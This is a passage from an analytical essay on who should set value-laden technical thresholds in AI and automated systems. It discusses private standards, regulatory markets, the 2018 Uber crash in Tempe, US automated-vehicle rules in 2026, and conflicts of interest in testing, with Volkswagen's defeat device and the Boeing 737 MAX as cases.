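A company that chooses badly may face a lawsuit or a recall. Mueller and Yoo (2025) stress in *Taking Standards Seriously* that general US law already applies to AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must still obey the law against lending discrimination. If a company develops or uses an AI system carelessly and someone gets hurt, the victim can sue for negligence or over a defective product.

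These remedies make the company's number provisional, but they work only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the number. A patient whose melanoma the app missed may not find out for months, and probably won't learn that a lower setting would have caught it. People who had a false alarm have usually suffered too little to sue. So if a case reaches court, the judge will probably hear from a patient whose melanoma was missed, but not from the people who would have had needless operations at a lower setting. The court can compensate that patient, but it is badly placed to choose a setting for everyone.

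Crashes are easier to notice but can be hard to explain. In 2016 NHTSA said that automated vehicles should record all the information needed to reconstruct an incident. Cooper and Levy explain that this is difficult because recording uses computing power that the car also needs for driving, and researchers had not yet found a way to log every event, in order, in such a fast system. An injured person may then need expensive help from experts in several disciplines to interpret whatever the car did record. Cooper and Levy want tools that would show non-specialists how a car's software handled its trade-offs, partly so that fewer cases would need those experts.

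Courts may also take their idea of reasonable care from the industry. Mueller and Yoo note that a company can cite its compliance with a widely accepted technical standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it acted reasonably. If the industry dominated the writing of that standard, the court may judge the company by the industry's own criteria.

### Would public agencies do any better?

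No legislature could choose every setting in a car or an app, so engineers have to keep some discretion. The argument is reasonable only if it is limited to choices that shift harm between people and that informed people could dispute. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves warn against fixing values permanently in a design, and prefer systems that let people make different value choices in different contexts. A hospital could then adjust the melanoma app to the number of dermatologists it employs. That would bring the decision closer to the patients, but the decision wouldn't be public unless the hospital told them about it.

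Agencies' own technical decisions can be as obscure as a company's, and industry can dominate them too. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They see this danger as a reason not to assume that public bodies serve the public better than private ones. Mulligan and Bamberger, who share the worry, oppose a single new agency for AI because a few very rich companies with similar interests could easily capture it. They would rather strengthen the agencies that already regulate particular fields.

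An agency can make an obscure decision visible to the public. The US Census Bureau protects people's answers with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to statistics before publication. More noise increases privacy but makes the figures less accurate, and few people could judge that trade-off from the mathematics. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, the Bureau published sample data from different versions of the system so that people who relied on the statistics could see how each version would affect them. This gave the public what Mulligan and Bamberger call "political visibility", the ability to see that a design settles a political question.

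A company could publish the same kind of comparison for its thresholds. The objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks that handing a number to an agency automatically makes it public, but it doesn't justify a company keeping its number secret.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania, make the strongest case for private rule-making. They favour voluntary standards that companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups agree on in an open process, rather than numbers that each company sets in secret. This would meet part of the complaint, since outsiders could join the process and read the result. They also accept that standards contain value judgements. A benchmark for bias, for example, implies that some risk of discrimination is acceptable. They doubt that the public would let a narrow, unaccountable group make such choices for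 long.

They call private standards a "second-best" solution. The ideal regulator would be democratic, expert and fast, but these qualities conflict, so private standards should be compared with governments as they actually are. Governments struggle to hire experts when a new AI PhD can earn as much as $800,000 in industry. Their rules also become outdated quickly. A California bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, would have put special duties on developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing, and several commentators said the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. This example is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of statutes, but it doesn't show that a private body would have chosen a better threshold.

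Their evidence for the private alternative comes mostly from the internet. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two sets of networking standards competed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned one in advance with the support of many governments, but it proved too complex to be practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, approved standards only after seeing them work, and its standards won. When Tim Berners-Lee and other early web developers later found the Task Force too slow, they founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which standardised the web quickly and successfully.

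Private bodies can write good technical standards, but Mueller and Yoo's internet cases are weakest as evidence about choices like the melanoma threshold, where the company and the people it affects want different things. A company that chose a bad networking standard hurt itself, because its products couldn't connect to other people's. A company that adopts a lenient limit on missed melanomas saves money, while the harm falls on patients. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards against bias may cost a company money without any immediate benefit.

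Mueller and Yoo rely on lawsuits, public opinion and above all the threat of regulation to make companies adopt strict standards anyway. They cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) on corporate environmentalism as evidence that such a threat can work. But they also give Washington's hostility to regulators under the second Trump administration as a reason to prefer private standards, which cost the state less. That hostility makes the threat of regulation less believable.

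The process also has to be fair. Most standards bodies can declare a consensus without unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, the other 85% can still declare a consensus if they have seriously considered the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, supporting those with less money and managing conflicts of interest. They admit that existing bodies fall short. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, have written dozens of AI standards, but independent experts and civil society groups can formally take part only through national bodies. A copy of their main standard on managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs, or about $250.

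### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose a different solution. They agree with Mulligan and Bamberger that relying on industry standards leaves value judgements to people whom voters can't hold to account, and with Mueller and Yoo that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements. In their proposed *regulatory markets*, governments would set the outcomes, and private regulators would work out how to achieve them. Governments would license and audit these regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to develop better methods. One that supervised banks, for instance, might build software to sample the banks' transactions automatically.

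In the melanoma example, the government might require an app to miss no more than 5% of melanomas and raise false alarms for no more than 10% of healthy users. System A, which missed one melanoma in 20, would pass, and System B, which missed eight, would fail. Private regulators would decide how to check the results, including which patients to test and how to monitor the app after release. This would let the public decide how to balance misses against false alarms while specialists handled the engineering.

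This works only if the government sets the figures. Hadfield and Clark would also let the government state an outcome as a principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" for self-driving cars. The private regulator would then probably decide what "reasonably low" means.

Companies that pay their regulator might also look for a lenient one, as critics say vendors can do with laboratories under Common Criteria. Hadfield and Clark expect government audits to stop this by checking whether each private regulator achieves the required outcomes. The auditors would need less expertise than if they wrote the tests themselves, but still enough to recognise a bad test. Their 2019 proposal rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and Hadfield and Clark don't expect it to work in all circumstances. Clark's own company would presumably have to buy a regulator's services.

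Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can define suitable outcomes for AI. They argue that a regulator can set a limit for air pollution, but that the risks of AI are often too varied for a simple measure. They are probably right about a general chatbot, since Hadfield and Clark themselves say that developers can't anticipate every use of such a system. Regulatory markets keep the value judgement in public hands only if the government can set a measurable outcome. Missed melanomas and car crashes are much easier to count, so for AI that detects melanomas or drives cars, a government could set the limit itself and leave private experts to devise the tests.

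## What does a hidden policy choice look like in a self-driving car?

No US authority has set a limit of this kind for self-driving cars. The engineers who write the software therefore choose how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before the car brakes, and how hard it then brakes. Cooper and Levy examine the related choice of how long the software should spend checking what the sensors have picked up. This technical choice affects who gets hurt. Several of Uber's settings became public only because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and federal investigators obtained the car's data.

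### Accuracy against speed

A self-driving car has cameras, radar that measures distance with radio waves, and lidar that measures it with laser light. Each sensor produces data many times a second, and the data can conflict. For example, one camera may already show a pedestrian who is still outside another camera's view. The software has to reconcile these differences to form a single picture of the road, which takes time.

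Computer scientists call a set of linked computers like this a *distributed system*. Cooper and Levy explain the difficulty with an analogy from a classic paper, in which several photographers try to photograph a sky full of migrating birds. No single photograph can hold the whole scene, the photographers can't all press the shutter at the same instant, and the birds keep moving. The photographers can count every bird once if they join their pictures slowly and carefully, but some birds may appear twice if they rush.

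"Accuracy" here means how well the combined picture matches the real scene at one moment, which engineers call *consistency*. For the melanoma app, "accuracy" meant the share of its answers that were right.

A self-driving car needs both accuracy and speed, and the best trade-off between them changes with its surroundings. Cooper and Levy compare the setting to a dial that has to move as the car drives. Designers of other systems can usually favour one or the other. A cash machine is slow because the bank's computers must agree on the account balance before it pays out. A social media site responds at once, so comments sometimes appear in the wrong order, which rarely hurts anyone.

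They contrast an empty country road with a busy street. Suppose a car is doing 60 mph on the country road when a camera picks up what may be a person 200 metres ahead. If the car brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 51 metres to stop. The software can spend more than five seconds checking whether it is a person, and the car will still stop in time. On the busy street, a car doing 25 mph needs only nine metres to stop, but a pedestrian may step out 12 metres ahead. The software then has about a quarter of a second to check before the car must brake. If it takes half a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph.

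Braking at the first sign of trouble is dangerous too, because a sudden stop can injure a passenger or cause the car behind to crash into the back. Making the software wait for more certainty before it brakes protects these people from false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a pedestrian. Choosing the setting therefore involves a value judgement, as it did with the melanoma app's alarm.

A faster computer would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to decide when the software should stop checking. The car can also slow down to allow more time for checking, but this makes the journey longer and holds up the traffic behind. Cooper and Levy don't say which setting is right for any road. They also accept that accuracy and speed don't correspond neatly to safety and efficiency, since a quick decision can be the safe one.

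### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report's timeline shows how the software classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

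| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
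| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Self-driving software needs an object's earlier positions to predict where the object is going. Uber's software stopped using those positions whenever it reclassified the object. The pedestrian was crossing the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history.

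The software also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assumed no goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The design put jaywalkers at more risk than people on crosswalks, though the NTSB does not describe anyone at Uber deciding that it should.

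With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the object. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding either of two limits. One capped braking at 7 m/s². The other capped how quickly braking could build up, at 5 m/s³, so the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking.

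In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a feature that Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason.

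When the one-second period ended, the car could brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

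### Was this a disagreement between sensors?

Cooper and Levy use the crash as their main example of the trade-off. They write that the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead, that the car failed to decide what to do for over six seconds, and that the sensors agreed only after the car had hit her.

The NTSB's account differs on each point. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It never identified her as a pedestrian, so its sensors never agreed that she was one. In the timeline, the first classification came from radar and all the later ones from lidar. This suggests that the main problem was unstable classification and lost tracking history more than a dispute between sensors. The software also detected 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was about to hit something and then, as programmed, did not brake.

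Cooper and Levy's trade-off appears in this crash mostly in the one-second pause. Uber had chosen to let the software take an extra second to confirm a hazard, and the car was travelling at about 19 metres a second.

The software also did not slow the car earlier, when it was unsure what was ahead. From about 44 mph, the car could have stopped in roughly 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's limits. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it was at least that far from the pedestrian until about 2.2 seconds before impact. So for more than three seconds after first detecting her, it could have stopped without emergency braking. Cooper and Levy are probably right that slowing down would have been safe, since they describe the road as otherwise empty.

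### What each setting traded away

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much each setting mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once at a steady 7 m/s², its speed on reaching that point would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. The other figures in this table come from the same kind of calculation, apart from the actual speed.

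| What the car does from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within both of Uber's limits | about 35 mph |
| The same, but braking builds up four times as fast (20 m/s³) | about 24 mph |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, with no build-up | about 18 mph |
| Brakes as hard as the tyres and road allow, with no build-up | stops after about 21 metres |

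These are idealised estimates. Real brakes take a moment to act, so the last two rows are too optimistic. But the calculation also leaves out the extra time a slower car would have given the pedestrian to get out of the way.

The one-second pause reduced the danger of needless emergency stops for passengers and for drivers behind. That danger was probably real. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not report how many followed sudden braking. But the pause increased the danger to anyone in front of the car when the alarm was real. In Tempe, even if the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the pause ended, it would have slowed only to about 37 mph by the time of impact.

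The limit on how fast braking could build up makes the ride smoother and softens the effect of a false alarm. An outsider would be least likely to ask about this setting, but it may have mattered more than the pause. Without the pause, and with permission to brake even if a collision was certain, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because it would have reached her before its braking reached even 7 m/s². Also raising the limit to 20 m/s³ would have cut the impact speed by another 11 mph.

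The cap of 7 m/s² also favoured the people in the car. Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The difference is small in everyday driving, but in this estimate the car collides at 18 mph when braking at 7 m/s² and stops just short at 9 m/s².

The hardest choice to defend is Uber's rule against hard braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. If the hazard is real, braking always helps the pedestrian, so the rule is useful only when the alarm is false. The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre could be reasonable in experimental software, which will make errors. It objected to combining that delay with the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and concluded that this part of the design made testing on public roads more dangerous.

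After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking to soften a collision and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms. At 25 mph, a car with the new settings needs only about 11 metres to stop. Uber had improved its software in other ways by then, so the lower speed doesn't fully explain that result. But the conflict between misses and false alarms evidently depended in part on how fast the company wanted to test.

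### Was the operator to blame?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department contributed by overseeing the tests too loosely.

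This is a good reason not to blame the crash on the software's settings alone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Cooper and Levy doubt that the operator could have intervened, because research suggests that drivers take 17 seconds on average to regain full control of an automated car. But Uber required its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, so an attentive operator should have been able to act much faster.

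However, Uber could suppress braking only because it expected the operator to brake instead. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed each operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. Uber's way of limiting false alarms therefore made pedestrians' safety depend on attention that people struggle to sustain.

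Uber had also removed a backup, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. The incompatibility was a real engineering problem, but Uber had put its cars on public roads before the companies solved it.

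### What regulators knew

None of these choices broke a federal safety standard. The Volvo still met every standard that applied to it after Uber added its software and turned off the emergency braking, because no standard covered either system. Arizona had no application process for such tests. Uber gave the state no statement about the tests before or during them, and it didn't have to as long as a person sat in the car.

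NHTSA invited developers to submit a *voluntary safety self-assessment*, a report on how they approached 12 topics, such as detecting and responding to objects. The NTSB criticised the process because the guidance gave few details, nobody had to submit a report, and NHTSA did not evaluate the reports it received. Only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, although 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied greatly in detail. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. A company could probably have covered all 12 topics without mentioning a setting like the one-second pause.

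The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and to judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough. This would have added a check before cars went onto public roads. In 2022, Cooper and Levy wrote that the assessments were still optional and that NHTSA had no way to compel them.

The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require an application from each developer and have experts review it. When the NTSB published its report, 20 months after the crash, the state had not changed its requirements, so another company could have run tests there as Uber had.

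Pennsylvania responded more strongly. Its officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced their 2018 guidance, under which a company that tests above 25 mph needs either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. A public body chose and published that 25 mph threshold. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one.

California required a permit and an annual report on how often the software disengaged or an operator took over. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that this could backfire. A developer could improve its figures by raising the threshold at which the software disengages, so that it keeps driving in situations it can barely handle. Regulators who publish these figures may therefore influence the threshold, which they never see.

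### US rules in late 2026

The United States has no federal standard for how a self-driving car must drive, while a 2024 British law requires ministers to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for these cars and write tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026.

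On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. In its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department promises the first safety standards for the competency of such vehicles. But Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is non-binding guidance.

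These standards would have to deal with the conflict Uber faced. A test that counted only collisions would reward a company whose cars braked for every shadow, while one that counted only needless stops would reward settings like Uber's pause. NHTSA would make the trade-off in public if it measured both and published the pass marks, but companies would still choose the numbers if they only had to show that they had considered the problem.

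NHTSA has moved faster on rules that assume a human driver. The law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026), reports that in March 2026 Morrison named the first standards the agency would adapt for vehicles without manual controls, which cover transmissions, windscreen defrosting and wipers. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency proposed to drop that requirement. Morrison says the aim is to keep the performance requirements and remove only the restrictions on design. A driverless car would then have to stop as well as any other once its brakes came on, but no standard would govern when its software must apply them.

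NHTSA has also moved to delay a rule on automatic emergency braking, the kind of system that was inactive in Tempe. The agency presents the extra time as a way to ensure a safe rollout in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

The Trump administration's 2025 framework for automated vehicles keeps the requirement that companies report crashes involving automated driving but will cut duplicate reporting, according to Future Transport News' *Trump Administration Introduces New US Automated Vehicle Framework*.

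Congress could give NHTSA stronger powers. The *SELF DRIVE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill drafted in January, would amend the law on the agency's authority over automated vehicles and add safety measures for them. Representative Latta introduced a bill with the same aims in February, and it went to committee. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy the technology.

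Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory *safety management systems*, in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Such a system is a company's formal process for finding and controlling risks, and after the Tempe crash the NTSB urged Uber to complete one. It might have led someone at Uber to question the one-second pause, but the company would still have made the decision. Duffy also wants a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Depending on its terms, the programme could weaken state controls before any federal driving standard exists.

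### Do recalls expose these choices?

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It has also faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, Claims Journal reported.

Neither case clearly involves a hidden policy choice. Waymo's engineers may have set a high threshold for recognising construction zones so that cars would not slow down needlessly, or the software may have failed to recognise the zones. The reported facts fit both explanations, but only the first would be a policy choice. Failing to stop for a school bus looks more like an error, since few informed people would defend it as a reasonable trade-off between children's safety and a shorter ride.

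A driverless car that pulls over whenever it detects a siren will often delay its passengers for nothing, while one that waits for more certainty may block an ambulance. NHTSA wrote to developers about emergency response on 8 July 2026, and Morrison said he wanted to "set a bit of a mark" that interfering with emergency crews was unacceptable. He set no numerical limit, so each company still has to decide how many needless stops to accept to avoid blocking an ambulance.

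## Does a company's interest bend its own tests?

A robotaxi company that decides how many needless stops to accept has a stake in the decision. Its passengers notice these stops and may switch to a rival, while the patient in a blocked ambulance is probably not a customer. People have a *conflict of interest* when others rely on them to judge something impartially but they gain more from one conclusion than another. An engineer who tests an employer's product has this conflict whenever a failed test would delay a launch or force a redesign.

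A company's conflict of interest can distort its tests in three ways, though it doesn't prove that any particular test is wrong. The company can cheat, for example by making its product behave differently during the test. Managers can press the employees who do the testing to approve something they doubt or keep quiet about a fault. And engineers can make honest, individually defensible choices that nearly all favour the product.

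### Cheating and honest bias

Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests of its diesel cars. US rules limit the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust, and makers measured them in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels contained a *defeat device*, software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved while the car was running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring exhaust while they drove, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company. Morgner and Benenson (2018), in *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts*, put the cost of Volkswagen's settlement at $14.7 billion.

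A public body had set the limit and published the test, so no engineer at Volkswagen had to decide what the law meant. Publishing the test also helped the company cheat, because it could write software to recognize it. Outsiders discovered the fraud only when they measured the cars in conditions the software did not recognize as a test.

Honest bias is harder to catch. Suppose a melanoma app really catches 80% of melanomas and the company hopes to advertise 90%. A test on 20 melanomas will show 90% or more about 21% of the time, by luck alone. If the first test shows 75%, the engineers look for a reason, find that some of the photographs were blurred, and collect a new set. If they are willing to run up to five tests in this way, the chance that at least one of them reaches 90% is

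1 − (1 − 0.206)⁵ ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. Nobody has falsified anything, and blurred photographs are a good reason to repeat a test. The bias arises because the engineers look for blurred photographs only after a bad result.

Morgner and Benenson suspect that a similar bias affected ZigBee, a wireless standard that an alliance of manufacturers wrote for products such as smart lamps. To make lamps easy to install, the alliance relied partly on one secret key that many manufacturers shared. Somebody posted the key on Twitter in 2015, and an attacker who had it could take full control of certified lamps. Morgner and Benenson think corporate security engineers may be too conscious of business goals to insist on strong security. They base this on published designs and conversations with alliance members, so it is a plausible interpretation more than a measured effect.

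Investigators have published far more internal evidence about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. The evidence shows pressure, deception and some choices that may have been honest.

### What MCAS did

The MAX is the latest version of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

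*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains how MCAS failed. Two small vanes on the fuselage, called *angle-of-attack sensors*, measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that vane wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again, and the cycle could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted.

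Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS could at first move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

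On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The Ethiopian aircraft's faulty vane indicated that the nose was about 75 degrees up while the other vane showed a normal climb, so software that compared the two could have detected the fault. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and pushed only once each time it activated, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

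### The four-second assumption

Boeing could rely on a single vane because of how it had rated the danger. Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its consequences would be, and a worse rating requires more safeguards. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them. Boeing concluded that pilots would counter an MCAS failure within four seconds, which helped put the failure in a milder category, "major", that did not require a second sensor as a backup.

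The assumed response time therefore worked much like a threshold, and setting it involved a value judgement about how slow a pilot the design should allow for. An average pilot, the slowest in 20 and the slowest in 1,000 would have very different response times. Assuming a longer time would have protected passengers whose crew was slow or confused, but Boeing would have had to pay for more safeguards.

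Boeing's four-second assumption followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and counter a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser, within that time. But when an international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the MAX's certification in 2019, it found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots react. An impartial engineer who followed the same guidance might also have assumed four seconds.

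Boeing still had to decide whether the guidance fitted MCAS. It assumed that an MCAS failure would look and feel to pilots like an ordinary runaway stabiliser. But a faulty vane also set off several other warnings and caused false readings of speed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the combined effect of these warnings, so the company had tested its assumption in easier conditions than the crews would face.

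The NTSB compared that assumption with the two flights that crashed and a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash. The pilots responded differently on each flight and never as Boeing had assumed. The earlier Lion Air flight landed safely because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use.

### The ten-second test

Boeing had evidence against its assumption six years before the first crash. In an email of 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer described simulator sessions in which two company pilots faced a runaway stabiliser. One recognised and countered it in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The faster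 pilot replied that more analysis was needed, Aviation Week reports.

Two pilots are far too few to show how often an airline crew would respond slowly. But both worked for Boeing and took part in a planned assessment, so they were probably better prepared than an airline crew. One of them still missed the four-second mark by more than six seconds. That was a good reason to run a larger test with ordinary airline pilots, but Boeing kept the four-second figure.

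Later decisions weakened the assumption. The engineer had asked whether pilots trained on MCAS, or at least aware of it, would respond fast enough. Boeing then left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's approval, so most pilots did not know it existed. Boeing also didn't repeat its safety assessments after it made MCAS more powerful in 2016.

Boeing never told the FAA about the ten-second result, and no rule specifically required it to. The House committee called this inexcusable and argued that companies should have to disclose such results. Without that requirement, a company that runs its own tests can send the regulator the evidence that supports its rating and withhold the rest.

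There is stronger evidence of deliberate deception about what MCAS was. The committee cites a 2013 email about a meeting at which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, the speed trim function, to avoid tougher certification and extra pilot training. In January 2021 Boeing entered into a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS and that, as a result, manuals and training materials lacked information on the system. Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to the airlines and other buyers of the aircraft, and $500 million to a fund for the victims' beneficiaries.

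The four-second assumption itself looks less like fraud. It was standard, it suited the company, and nobody with enough authority wanted to reopen it.

### Working for Boeing and the regulator at once

Under delegated certification, some of the people who were supposed to catch such mistakes worked for Boeing. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to authorise a whole unit within a company, not just individual engineers, to carry out certification work. In legal theory, members of the unit act independently of the company when they represent the FAA, though it still pays their salaries.

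The FAA divided the work on the MAX into 93 certification plans. It first kept 58 and delegated 35 to Boeing's unit, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) on the FAA's aircraft certification process, but the division changed during the project. Elias reports that in September 2016, six months after Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not examine it closely.

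In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also authorised to represent the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, the engineer recommended a closer look at its repeated activation. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, another engineer wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting decided that the design did not need to change, because other systems would react to such a failure. The first engineer's concerns never reached the FAA.

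No one made a threat in these exchanges, and the engineers who dismissed the problem may have believed what they wrote. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage the condition with familiar techniques. An FAA employee might have accepted the same answer, but could at least have insisted without inconveniencing colleagues, and the FAA would have learned that someone had raised the question.

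After the FAA found signs of undue pressure at Boeing, the company surveyed the members of its certification unit in 2016. Almost 40% of respondents said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 25% had felt it from outside their chain of command. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision. In 2018 and 2019, seven internal audits by the unit found no violations of the FAA's rules on undue pressure, but one found that members lacked confidence in the process for reporting it. The audits had the same weakness as the tests, because Boeing was examining itself.

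### Two official verdicts on delegation

The House committee concluded that the FAA's system for overseeing Boeing created "inherent conflicts of interest" that had put passengers in danger. It also described cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of those who responded thought the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry.

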